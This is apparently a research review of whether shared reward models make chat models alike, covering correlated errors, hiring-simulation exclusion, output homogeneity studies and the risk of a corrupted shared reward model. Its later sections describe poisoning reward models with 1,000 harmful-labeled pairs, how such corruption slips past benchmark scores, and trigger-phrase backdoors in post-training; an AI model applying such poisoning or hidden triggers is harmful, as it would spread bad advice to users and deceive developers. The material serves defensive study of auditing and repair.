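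Another of the study's experiments more closely resembles a shared reward model. Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Suppose this judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. Both models are then wrong on the remaining 20 questions. If the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60 percent of them, the judge marks those 12 answers as correct, and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60.

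A stronger model might answer 90 questions correctly, including all those the judge gets right. If the judge marks 10 of its correct answers wrong and accepts 6 of its 10 mistakes, the model scores 86. Kim and colleagues found that real judge models also overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own developer or family.

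A reward model with the same weakness would misreport quality, and training on its scores would make the mistakes it accepts more common. Policies from its own family might be affected most. The experiment did not train any models on the judge's verdicts, so the effect of training is an inference.

### Improvements that miss the shared failures

A study of commercial systems points to a possible reason why accurate models make the same mistakes. Toups and colleagues tracked the three competing systems for each of their emotion, speech and sentiment tasks from 2020 to 2022, counting a wrong classification as a failure. Whenever a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next, they checked which of its earlier failures it had fixed.

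On average, both of a system's rivals also failed on about 27 percent of the cases it could have fixed, but on only about 10 percent of the cases it did fix. Most fixes were for cases that at least one rival already got right.

A system can become more accurate without reducing the number of failures it shares with other systems. Between 2020 and 2021, the error rate of Amazon's sentiment system on the WAIMAI dataset fell by 2.5 percentage points. The system corrected 78 cases that both rivals had failed, but it began to fail 78 others that both rivals failed, so the number of systemic failures did not change.

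This pattern means that as a system improves, it shares a larger fraction of its remaining failures with its rivals. Suppose a system has 100 failures, 27 of them shared with both rivals, and it fixes 30, of which only 3 are shared. Of the 70 failures left, 24, or 34 percent, are shared. Repeated improvements of this kind would make accurate systems fail on increasingly similar cases, even if they shared no components.

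A developer who trains a better chat model may likewise leave most of the shared failures in place. Further training on a common reward model's scores could reinforce these failures if the reward model caused them, but a different reward model might not help if they come from difficult prompts. Evidence from the commercial systems does not show which explanation is right, because their suppliers disclose too little for Toups and colleagues to test whether shared components were responsible.

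Human experts can also fail on the same cases. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists had more homogeneous outcomes than two diagnostic models, although people share no weights or training files. Shared failures alone are therefore weak evidence that models share a component.

The overlap between the two models' failures varied with skin tone, while the overlap between the dermatologists' failures did not vary significantly. For the darkest skin tones, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their failures were independent, and for the lightest, 1.5 points less often. A modest overlap across all cases can therefore hide a larger one in a particular group.

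### How many people every model rejects

Even when errors are correlated, few people may end up with bad outcomes everywhere. Kim and colleagues estimated how many applicants would get no interviews if employers used language models to screen résumés. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job.

If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would be rejected by all of them. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75 percent would be. When the firms used different language models, about 20 percent were rejected by every firm, far fewer than with a shared ranking but far more than with independent decisions. Kim and colleagues note that some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

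Exclusion was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company, or when only each company's latest model was used, than when models were chosen at random. Both differences were small compared with the increase when every firm used the same model. If reward models behave similarly, developers would gain more from using several checkpoints instead of one than from choosing those checkpoints from different suppliers. The simulation does not test this directly, because its language models make the decisions themselves, whereas a reward model only influences the models that make them.

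The researchers also simulated a market in which each firm could hire one person. When the firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. In hiring, this can look like an advantage of monoculture, because people with less time to apply are at less of a disadvantage. For someone who wants a good answer from a chat model, it is only a disadvantage, because trying more models helps less.

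Gorecki and Hardt report milder results in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, where exclusion by all 50 language models was rare. They think the most realistic prospect is a middle ground between monoculture and widely varying outcomes. Their results are compatible with the hiring simulation. The open models among the 50 range from 1 billion to 141 billion parameters, and a single unusual model is enough to prevent exclusion. Each simulated firm also rejected three in four applicants, which makes unanimous rejection much more likely.

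Gorecki and Hardt also used four wordings of the prompts and found that this produced some diversity even within one model. This is encouraging for developers who share a reward model, since they differ in much more than wording. But the experiment varied the input to the model that makes the decision, whereas a reward model checkpoint gives the same prompt and response practically the same score for every developer. Any diversity therefore has to come from the policies and how developers train them.

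### Correlated bias before and after post-training

Developers use reward models during post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chat model. The most relevant hiring study is therefore *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different developer and with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

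Each prompt described a job vacancy and two applicants, and the model chose which one to interview. The researchers made eight versions of one applicant by changing the name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. They wrote 760 prompts across 76 occupations and ran all eight versions of each prompt 20 times, for 121,600 decisions per model. An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

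| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic exclusion, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Systemic exclusion, least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Systemic exclusion, most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Variation in decisions explained by applicants' qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |

If each model had an even chance of favoring either applicant and the models decided independently, nine or more would reject the same person about 1 percent of the time. The base models did so more often than that, and post-training tripled their rate.

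Shared prejudice does not appear to explain most of the increase. Bone and colleagues separated the correlation between models into two parts. Agreement about how race, gender and age should change a decision rose by 0.09 on average, while agreement about the applicants apart from these traits rose by 0.38. Post-trained models' decisions also depended more on how well an applicant's skills, previous job titles and degree matched the vacancy. The task required rejecting one of two applicants, and the models agreed more at least partly because they were better at it.

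Post-training made the models an average of 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. Among post-trained models, applicants over 40 had an average exclusion rate of 20.1 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for younger applicants. Post-training also shifted choices toward Black applicants by an average of 1.5 points and toward female applicants by 1.1 points, but these shifts came largely from a few unusual models.

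Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training worsened inequality between groups. The gap between the most and least excluded groups did grow in absolute terms, from 5.4 to 9.5 points, but it narrowed in relative terms. The most excluded group's rate was nearly three times the least excluded group's before post-training and less than twice as high afterward.

The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the question models are asked. When models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates were below 1 percent in every group for base models and between 47 and 55 percent for post-trained ones. Older applicants again did worse after post-training, so the direction of the age bias is more reliable than any particular exclusion rate.

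A shared reward model could produce a shift like this, in which rival models move the same way during post-training. So could shared instruction data, or simply similar goals. The study does not record which components the ten developers shared, but for one model it can narrow down the cause. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from several stages of training its Olmo models, and Bone and colleagues ran the test on each:

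| Olmo checkpoint | Effect of being over 40 on the chance of an interview |
|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 points |
| After direct preference optimization | −9.4 points |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | −9.3 points |

The age bias in Olmo doubled during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. It hardly changed when the model learned from preference pairs, the stage where a reward model's judgments would usually matter. The bias therefore came mainly from the example responses, and replacing a reward model would probably have done little to reduce it. This result covers only one bias in one family of models, and the stage responsible may differ for other biases. Gaebler and colleagues showed that preference labels containing a strong gender bias can pass it on to a model.

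## How alike open chat models already are, and whether reward models explain it

Chat models are often asked for things that have many good answers, such as a slogan or a story, whereas hiring decisions and multiple-choice questions allow only a few. The Amazon team's reward model had its clearest effect in creative writing. If shared reward models make chat models alike, the similarity should appear in these open-ended answers.

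### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4 into a dataset called Infinity-Chat. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 open and closed models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety.

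The comparison used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Two texts score close to 1 if they mean the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

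Responses from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose developers are in different countries, had an average similarity of 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) also found high similarity between models' responses, and larger models tended to be closer to the consensus. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

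### A stricter baseline

Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, so they would score well above 0.2 even if their ideas had nothing in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore chose a stricter null model. They took the original answers from 43 open models and paired those that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief.

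These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The original study's pairs were therefore still more alike than these, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. But 90 percent of the answers from the 43 open models compared time to a river, and only 3 percent compared it to weaving. The answers were still very similar, but they formed one main group instead of two.

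Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might often choose it too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models are instead more varied than the text they should match.

### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models without embeddings by asking for a single word, with prompts such as "Name a tree", and counts two answers as the same only if the words match. The first version covered 44 models and 31 prompts. When asked just to pick a word, 27 of the 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries (Parikh, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, 2026).

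The current version covers 105 open and closed models and 96 prompts, with eight tries each. "Serendipity" makes up 46 percent of the answers to the open request, while "oak" makes up 95 percent of the trees named and "hammer" 95 percent of the tools. Models that avoid the most common answer often agree on the next one. For example, mustard makes up 91 percent of the condiments named other than ketchup.

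Parikh compared the models' answers with people's in 20 categories, using survey data from around 2004 in which American students listed examples, and took each student's first one. The most common answer accounts for 69 percent of the models' answers on average and 36 percent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, 31 percent of the students listed oak first. The students were a narrow group, so a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

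Heavily post-trained assistants from major developers gave the most conventional answers, and lightly trained or persona-tuned models gave the least conventional ones. Much of that difference disappeared when the persona-tuned models always gave their most probable answer. That answer was often the same as the other models', but the persona-tuned models otherwise gave it less consistently.

### How one taste could narrow several models

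Jiang and colleagues also tested how well automatic evaluators handle prompts with many good answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses. They then compared these with scores from six highly ranked reward models and four language-model judges. The scores followed the average human rating less closely when responses were of similar quality or when annotators disagreed most.

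Some of this drop would occur with any evaluator, because when responses are about equally good, chance differences between annotators account for more of the variation. The results do not show how much of the drop comes from the reward models' own errors.

Errors on evenly matched responses can still matter in training. Suppose annotators split evenly between two metaphors, but a reward model makes the earlier one-point error in favor of one of them. With $\beta = 0.5$ again, two policies that used that metaphor 60 and 20 percent of the time would use it 92 and 65 percent of the time after training with this reward model. A user who asked both policies would get that metaphor from both 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. If the developers used separate reward models that favored different metaphors, training would make the policies differ more.

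A policy's outputs can also become less varied when the reward model is exactly right. If 60 percent of people prefer one metaphor to another, the Bradley–Terry formula makes its reward higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that had used both metaphors equally often would use the popular one 98 percent of the time. Any other accurate reward model would have the same effect, so developers could end up with similar chat models without sharing a reward model checkpoint.

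### Rival causes

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the likeness open. Shared reward models are one candidate among several.

Chat models learn from much of the same pretraining data, so their base models may already favor the same answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that showed the format but covered none of the tested topics. The model still developed favorites, such as comparing time to a river. When they added one example per topic that used the model's existing favorite, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92 percent of answers. The model did not pick up comparisons to implausible foods, such as time as a sandwich, from one example each, and it took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor before the model adopted it.

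Developers also train on **synthetic data** from the same few models, which can pass on those models' tendencies. In the fine-tuning data for the open model OLMo, Parikh found a simulated random-word tool that returned "serendipity" most often. This is only a correlation, and the word appears in just 395 of 2.15 million examples.

Separate reward models can also learn the same biases from shared **preference data**. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured response 89.5 percent of the time, and it looked for the source of such biases in the training data of widely used reward models. The data may also lack the responses that some people would prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 models everyday questions and found that their English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular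 values and self-expression. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one with traditional values. Annotators can't express a preference for an answer they never see, so a reward model trained on their choices can't learn that preference.

Finally, **preference training itself** may favor conventional text, whichever dataset or reward model a developer uses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct. The annotators tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. If a reward model learns this taste, its score is roughly

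$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for typical text. Putting this score into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When several responses are equally good, preference training makes the already common ones more common. Suppose $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so that training squares the probabilities and then rescales them to add up to 1. A policy that used the river 60 percent of the time and four other metaphors 10 percent each would now use the river 90 percent of the time. One that used the river 40 percent of the time and six others 10 percent each would reach 73 percent. The chance that both answer with the river rises from 24 to 65 percent, even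 if their reward models differ. Here preference training amplifies a tendency that both models already had from pretraining.

### Before and after preference training

Some open releases include a checkpoint from each stage of training. Parikh measured how often these checkpoints' one-word answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
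|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained on preference pairs. In this step, models partly learn to answer at all, because a base model may continue the text instead. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that the base models gave to about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

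"Serendipity" came from fine-tuning. The base version of the largest OLMo model never gave the word, but after supervised fine-tuning the model gave it in 14 percent of tries. Preference training then reduced this to 7 percent, and reinforcement learning to 2 percent.

Fortier and colleagues also found strong convergence right after supervised fine-tuning, in two OLMo and two Tülu models. For most prompts, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.7. Since answers with different ideas also score about 0.7, this is weaker evidence of convergence than their metaphor experiment.

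How much preference training reduces a model's variety depends partly on the training before it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks. The version that learned to reason from the outputs of two teacher models lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4 percent in preference training (DPO). The other version, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, lost 38 percent and then 23 percent. The second version was itself fine-tuned from the first, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data.

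*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives more weight to preference training, in this case DPO. It sorted ten answers to each of 200 questions into groups of similar answers. The average number of groups per question was 9.28 for the base model, 8.63 after fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages reduced it by about the same amount. The number of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 0 for the base model to 3 after fine-tuning and 8 after DPO. The paper calls DPO the main driver because of these counts, but they rest on very few questions.

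Most of these comparisons measure variety within one model, which can become more repetitive without becoming more like other models. Only Parikh's test measures the distance to other developers' models. The preference stage was DPO in every case, and the later reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. None of the experiments trained a policy by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores, so they can't rule out a larger effect from that method.

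Reward models may also influence supervised fine-tuning. The example responses often come from chat models that have already had preference training, and a new model could pick up the preferences those models learned. Researchers comparing training stages would then attribute that effect to supervised fine-tuning.

### Varying only the reward model

The matched comparison described earlier would separate these causes, but no published study appears to have used it to measure how similar models' answers are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* comes closest. It trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with each of four public reward models, using prompts from one dataset and putting the rewards on the same scale. The reward model that improved quality most varied by policy. The study reports gains in reward but not how similar the policies' answers became. Comparing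 answers from policies trained this way would be enough to measure that similarity.

Studies of reward models suggest that replacing a shared checkpoint would change some preferences but not others. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, so a policy could learn a different answer from each.

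Other preferences are shared by more reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), reward models with similar positions on RewardBench also tended to rank words similarly. Developers who choose among the top-scoring reward models may therefore get similar judgments from different suppliers.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models score text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for preference data. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push Qwen and Gemma policies toward Llama's way of writing. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in trained policies.

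### When likeness is a failure

Variety often falls because a model stops making mistakes, and two models that give the same correct answer do no harm. To separate this from other losses of variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83 percent of the loss remained, but on a programming test only 38 percent did, so most of the loss in programming came from wrong programs disappearing.

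*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models' output was less varied than people's, with both good and bad effects. Models used fewer kinds of algorithm than human programmers, but their programs were more often correct and efficient. The models' book reviews were overwhelmingly positive, even for books that had divided human readers, so someone who wanted to know why people disliked a book would get a poor answer from each model.

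Outcome homogenization occurs when models give similar answers that are bad for the same people. In the study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 15,000 people in five countries chose between responses that expressed different values, and the 21 models' English answers matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. Switching models would not help many of the others. Asking a model for several different answers might help, since one model expressed far more varied values when the researchers told it to write four responses that reflected diverse values.

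Neither the Infinity-Chat comparison nor the census tested whether models give dangerous advice on the same prompts. Similar wording may not indicate this, because two models may describe an iPhone case in the same words but refuse different harmful requests, or write quite differently but recommend the same unsafe dose of a medicine.

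## What happens when a widely shared reward model is corrupted

Ordinary errors in a reward model make some of a chat model's answers worse, but a corrupted reward model could do more harm by favoring bad advice across whole subjects. Someone might corrupt a checkpoint by tampering with its weights or preference data, or a processing mistake might reverse the labels. When chat models share a checkpoint, one such event is far more likely to affect all of them, although the average number affected stays the same.

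### The average and the worst case

Suppose developers train 20 chat models. Each reward model checkpoint has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted, and a corrupted checkpoint affects every chat model trained on it. If all 20 chat models use one checkpoint, the expected number affected is 20 × 0.01, or 0.2. If they use five checkpoints, with four chat models on each, the expected number is 5 × 0.01 × 4, which is also 0.2.

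The averages are equal, but the chances of a small and a large accident are very different:

| Checkpoints in use | Reaches at least one chat model | Reaches at least 10 | Reaches all 20 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for all 20 chat models | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.96 |
| Five, one with 12 chat models and four with 2 each | 4.9% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1.58 |
| Five, with 4 chat models each | 4.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.79 |
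| Twenty, with 1 chat model each | 18.2% | under 1 in a trillion | under 1 in a trillion | 0.20 |

If all 20 chat models share one checkpoint, corruption reaches all of them or none. If they use five checkpoints, it reaches all 20 only if all five are corrupt, which has a probability of $0.01^5$. But the probability that at least one checkpoint is corrupt and damages the models that use it rises from 1 percent to $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9 percent.

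The variance in the last column has a simple formula. Let $N$ be the number of chat models, $q$ the probability that a checkpoint is corrupt, and $s_j$ the share of chat models that learn from checkpoint $j$. Checkpoint $j$ adds $N s_j$ affected chat models with probability $q$ and none otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of $q(1-q)N^2 s_j^2$. If the checkpoints are independent, their variances add up:

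$$\text{Var} = q(1-q)\,N^2 \sum_j s_j^2.$$

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which Longpre and colleagues applied to downloads. It is 0.2 for five equally popular checkpoints and 0.4 for the five unequal ones in the table's second row, which therefore have the same variance as two and a half equal checkpoints would. The 30-day downloads that Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded for five reward models give an index of 0.53, equivalent to just under two equally downloaded models. Downloads are weak evidence of use, but they suggest that counting available checkpoints would greatly overstate the real variety.

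The benefit of a lower variance depends on how harm grows with the number of affected chat models. If each affected model adds the same amount of harm, the arrangements have the same expected harm. If harm grows with the square of the number affected, the expected harm is the variance plus the square of the average number affected. This is 4.00 for one checkpoint and 0.83 for five equal ones.

Harm could grow faster than the number of affected models because users lose their alternatives. Someone who picks two of the 20 chat models at random gets two affected ones 1 percent of the time if all the models share one checkpoint, and 0.17 percent of the time if they use five. Other harms require only one affected chat model. If one gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks, the other 19 offer little protection. For these harms, a single shared checkpoint is safer because there is less chance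 that any model is affected.

### Attackers and shared data

The calculation assumes that each checkpoint has the same, independent probability of being corrupted. But an attacker would choose which checkpoint to corrupt, and with just one could reach all 20 chat models in the first row of the table, 12 in the second, 4 in the third and 1 in the last. The most popular checkpoint is the most attractive target because it reaches the most models, so its risk may be well above 1 percent.

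According to a Freedom to Tinker blog post about computer viruses (2004), popular products carry an extra risk, the "monoculture penalty", because they attract more attacks and because an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it tries to infect run the same product. Only the first reason applies to reward models, since a corrupted checkpoint does not copy itself from one developer to another.

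Corrupted preference data is a different problem because it can reach several checkpoints at once. Suppose a fifth of each checkpoint's 1 percent risk comes from a dataset that all five use, and the rest arises separately. The chance that corruption reaches all 20 chat models is then about one in 500, compared with one in ten billion if all the risk were independent. Adding more checkpoints would barely lower that chance if they used the same data.

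If $\rho$ is the correlation between the corruption of any two checkpoints, and $C$ is the sum of squared shares, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var} = q(1-q)\,N^2\,\left[\,C + \rho\,(1-C)\,\right].$$

In this example $\rho$ is about 0.2, which raises the variance for five equal checkpoints from 0.79 to 1.42. If $\rho$ were 1, the variance would be the same with five checkpoints as with one.

### How 1,000 preference pairs corrupted two reward models

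In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) showed that a small amount of narrow training can reverse a leading reward model's judgment of advice. They worked with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. The Amazon team used the original Qwen version to train its chat model.

Each fine-tuning run used 1,000 preference pairs from one domain, either medical or financial advice. Each pair contained a sound response and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful one labeled as better. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound response says that a medical professional must see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need for emergency care. The researchers kept the two kinds of response similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded.

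They then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, careers and home safety. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models could not do well just by recognizing the first language model's style. In the table, a positive lead means the harmful response scored higher on average.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama: harmful response scored higher | Llama: average lead | Qwen: harmful response scored higher | Qwen: average lead |
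|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −37.1 | 0% | −20.7 |
| Polite medical advice (control) | 9.5% | −3.0 | 7.3% | −3.1 |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | +2.6 | 91.5% | +2.7 |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | +3.6 | 95.7% | +2.9 |

The preference for harmful responses spread beyond the training domain. In the seven domains left out of its fine-tuning, the Llama version scored the harmful response higher in 86 percent of pairs after medical training and 97 percent after financial training. The lowest rate was 55 percent, for relationship advice after medical training.

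The control separates the effect of harmful labels from the effect of narrow fine-tuning. It used 1,000 pairs of sound medical responses, with the label favoring the politer one in each pair. This produced some harmful preferences, but far fewer than the harmful labels did. The control is imperfect because the polite responses were also longer and less specific. When Puri and Prakash updated all of the Llama version's weights instead of a small added set, the control's rate of harmful preference rose to 19.4 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for harmful medical training.

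The corruption was hard to detect from overall scores on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The Llama version's score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training. Both scores are still higher than the original Qwen version's 77.9, so a developer choosing by overall score would have picked either corrupted Llama version over the original Qwen one. Scores on the safety part of the benchmark fell further, by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but the corrupted models still got most of that part right.

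The effect was also weaker outside requests for advice. On eight open-ended questions, the Llama version preferred the harmful response 17 percent of the time after medical training and 37 percent after financial training. The rates for the Qwen version were 24 and 51 percent. Rates varied greatly by question. After financial training, the Llama version preferred the harmful response in 90 percent of pairs about a husband and 3 percent of pairs about historical figures.

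These experiments are most informative about someone who alters a finished checkpoint and gets developers to download it, and much less so about harmful pairs hidden in the original training data. A thousand harmful pairs would make up about 0.004 percent of Skywork's 26 million training pairs, and the sound pairs might cancel their effect. Almost every result also comes from a single training run.

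The results weaken the assumption of independence, since training on the same 1,000 pairs reversed both reward models' preferences. After financial training, the two versions preferred the harmful response in 97.6 and 95.7 percent of the same test pairs, so both must have preferred it in at least 93 percent. Both versions came from one company and learned from the same preference data, so reward models from different suppliers might react less alike.

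Reward models can have weaknesses even when no one has tampered with them. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that top-ranked reward models can score gibberish above good answers.

### Whether chat models would follow

Puri and Prakash acknowledge that the danger to chat models is an inference, because they did not train one on their corrupted reward models. The formula for the ideal policy suggests the danger could be large. With $\beta = 0.5$, a 2.6-point reward lead for a harmful response multiplies its odds by about 190. If a policy choosing between two responses gave the harmful one 2 percent of the time before training, it would give that response about 80 percent of the time afterward.

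Real training may not get that far, because a policy can learn only from responses it generates. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a hidden form of corruption that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. They trained Llama and Qwen models with PPO, corrupting the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model's preference data, or both.

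A corrupted reward model alone had almost no effect. When the fine-tuning examples were also corrupt, all the chat models learned the harmful behavior except the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning probably gave the models a tendency that the reward model could strengthen. This fits Shang and colleagues' result on responses that a model almost never produces.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) gives a similar account of image generators. A corrupted reward signal took hold in a generator that already produced the target concept in 3.9 percent of its images. Another generator had produced the concept in none of 256 images, and the paper suggests that its training rarely encountered anything for the corrupted reward to reinforce.

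A reward model that prefers harmful advice in ordinary conversations might corrupt a policy more easily than a reward model that depends on a secret phrase. Chat models sometimes give bad medical or financial advice without any tampering, so training would have something to reinforce. Puri and Prakash cite experiments by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which open models did learn from harmful rewards after a short period of fine-tuning got them started.

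Accidental corruption of a reward model can also affect the chat models trained with it. In the examples in *CleanRM* (2026), chat models trained with reward models that had learned from noisy labels complied with harmful requests disguised as role-play, while those trained with a corrected reward model refused them. These examples are a case study and do not show how often this happens.

A model can rank harmful text above sound text without writing harmful text itself, so preferences should be used cautiously to predict behavior. Puri and Prakash trained the underlying language models directly on the harmful pairs with DPO. The Llama model's preference for harmful responses, measured by the probability it assigned to each text, rose from 25 percent to between 67 and 71 percent. Yet a judge found no misaligned response among 800 that the DPO-trained models wrote to open-ended questions.

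A corrupted reward model may not make every chat model trained with it harmful. Suppose each of the 20 chat models has an even chance of resisting a corrupted reward model, independently of the others. With one shared checkpoint, the probability that all 20 become harmful then falls from 1 percent to about one in 100 million. The probability that at least five become harmful is still 0.99 percent, almost 30 times the 0.036 percent for five equally popular checkpoints.

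### Finding a corrupted checkpoint

Sharing a reward model has the advantage that many developers can pool their effort to examine one checkpoint. Bruce Schneier makes the same argument about operating systems in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), on the blog Schneier on Security. He thinks one system secured by experts is much safer than two set up by less expert staff, because variety takes money and skill.

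For example, suppose an audit finds corruption 60 percent of the time, and the developers can run five audits. Five independent audits of one shared checkpoint would all miss its corruption 1 percent of the time. If the developers instead used five checkpoints and audited each one once, they would miss corruption in any given checkpoint 40 percent of the time.

If developers replace every checkpoint that fails an audit with a clean one, the expected number of affected chat models falls from 0.2 to 0.002 with one shared checkpoint, but only to 0.08 with five checkpoints. The shared checkpoint now does better even if harm grows with the square of the number of models affected, with an expected harm of 0.04 against 0.33. It is worse only in the most extreme case, where corruption reaches all 20 chat models. The probability of that is one in 10,000 with the shared checkpoint and one in a trillion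 with five.

The advantage disappears if the audits all miss the same flaws. Five teams that each run RewardBench 2 learn little more than one team does. Developers may also assume that someone else has checked a popular checkpoint, and so nobody audits it.

A better test can be small if the auditor knows what to look for. The original Llama version scored the sound response higher in all 799 advice pairs, while the corrupted versions usually scored the harmful one higher. Ten such pairs would almost certainly have exposed the corruption, but they would not expose a reward model that scores responses wrongly only when a secret phrase appears, because its scores would be normal on every ordinary test.

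Fine-tuning also narrowed the range of the Llama version's scores on RewardBench 2 by a factor of three to six. This did not affect the benchmark result, which depends only on which response scores highest. An auditor who knew the original range could tell that the model had changed, but not that it had been corrupted, because harmless training on polite advice also narrowed the range.

When the original file is available, comparing the two files is simpler still. Publishers can sign a checkpoint so that developers can confirm they have the released version. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that Hugging Face offers signing but few publishers use it, and that platforms have no common standard for checking a model's integrity. Safer file formats stop a downloaded model from running hidden code on the developer's computer, but they don't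 protect against harmful behavior the model learned in training. Signatures don't either, since a publisher can unknowingly sign a reward model trained on corrupted data.

### Repairing the chat models

Once someone finds the corruption, the publisher of a shared checkpoint can release one corrected version for everybody. This protects future chat models and any developer who runs best-of-n on live prompts, but it does not repair policies already trained on the corrupted scores.

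The earlier in training a developer used the reward model, the more work the repair takes. The Amazon team, which used its reward model only in the last stage, could go back to the version saved before that stage and repeat the stage with clean scores. A developer who used the corrupted reward model early would have to repeat the later stages as well. Preference labels the reward model produced would also need replacing, including copies other developers had downloaded.

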